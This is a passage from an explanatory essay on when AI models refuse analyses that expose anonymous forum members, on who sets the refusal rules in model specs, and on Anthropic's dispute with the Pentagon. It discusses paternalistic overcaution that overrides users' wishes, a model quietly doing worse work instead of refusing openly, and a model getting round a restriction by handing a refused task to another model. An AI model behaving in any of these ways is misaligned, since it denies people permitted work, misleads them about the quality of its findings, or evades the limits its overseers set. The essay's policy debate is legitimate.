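But paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good, and a model that won't name the critic is protecting her, not the drug maker. The charge is stronger when the model overrides the members' own wishes. A member who has written for years about a side effect that doctors dismiss may want the manufacturer to read every word, and a model that removes her story to protect her takes that choice away from her. Mowshowitz quotes a passage from the new Spec that warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The firm can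 avoid much of this by asking members, in its forum notice, whether they want to be quoted.

### Can a client just switch models?

The drug maker could take a refused request to another company, or the firm could run an open model on its own computers, as the researchers who studied cybercrime forums did. No developer can monitor what a downloaded model does. If one developer refuses and the others don't, the members may be just as exposed, and the analysis may be less careful.

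This is a good reason not to rely mainly on refusals, but they still have some effect. Many harmful requests come from people who are in a hurry or haven't thought about the members, and a model that offers totals instead of a list may give them all they need. Someone who switches models to get the list has to explain to colleagues why the usual one wouldn't produce it, and one of them may object, as a human analyst might have. Mowshowitz notes that the new version of the Spec also bars models from getting around restrictions by delegating the work. An agent that has refused to name the critic therefore shouldn't hand the search to a different model.

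Refusals work best when it is hard to switch to another model. A bank that has built its support system around one model won't replace it to get a single analysis the model refuses to do, but a marketing analyst with a file of forum posts can switch in minutes.

### Who decides what the model refuses?

Neither the forum's members nor the drug maker elected the company that trained the model. If a few developers decide which analyses are acceptable, they have considerable power over what businesses and researchers can find out. A model can also refuse by mistake, and the user has no way to appeal.

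OpenAI uses a version of this argument. It doesn't train models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society. OpenAI wrote that doing so would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It prefers a few firm rules that people can read and dispute. A published rule against identifying anonymous critics gives a model much less power than general permission to refuse whatever seems harmful to someone.

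Publishing the rules doesn't make them fair to everyone. OpenAI says that any employee can propose changes and the public can send feedback, and Constantin reports that it invited the public to say where they disagree with the new version. Businesses that use the models have good reason to answer, but a member of a migraine forum probably doesn't know that the rules affect her. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is little independent guidance on how to write model specs. Developers could start by consulting patient groups and forum moderators on the rules about analyzing other people's speech.

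A mistaken refusal also needs a remedy. The model should say plainly that it has refused and which rule it applied, so the firm can ask a person at the developer to review the decision. If the model quietly did a worse job instead, the firm would have no stated refusal to appeal, and the report could contain false findings.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense shows what can happen when a developer insists on limits that protect people who are not its customers. Anthropic asked for assurances that the government would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk.

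The government's position has serious arguments in its favor. The armed forces answer to elected officials, and Congress and the courts can limit what they do. A private company that sets further limits is not accountable to voters or to the people it wants to protect. A military that depends on a supplier's model also has reason to worry that the supplier could change it.

In Anthropic's favor, a company doesn't normally have to sell its product for every lawful purpose. The Americans under surveillance would have no part in the contract and might never find out about it. If the law doesn't yet cover what a model can do with millions of messages, a supplier's refusal may be the only limit for a while. The same is true of the migraine forum, where American law would probably let the firm profile every member.

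Courts have ruled both ways. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

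The appeals court's reasoning could worry any developer that wants to protect outsiders, because training a model to refuse certain tasks is one way of influencing the model. A drug maker can't designate a developer a supply-chain risk, but it can take its business elsewhere, and a developer with firm limits has to be willing to lose that business.

Anthropic asked its government customer to agree to limits on surveillance instead of relying only on Claude to detect it. That was sensible, because a model summarizing one person's messages can't detect whether the government is also using it to summarize everyone else's.
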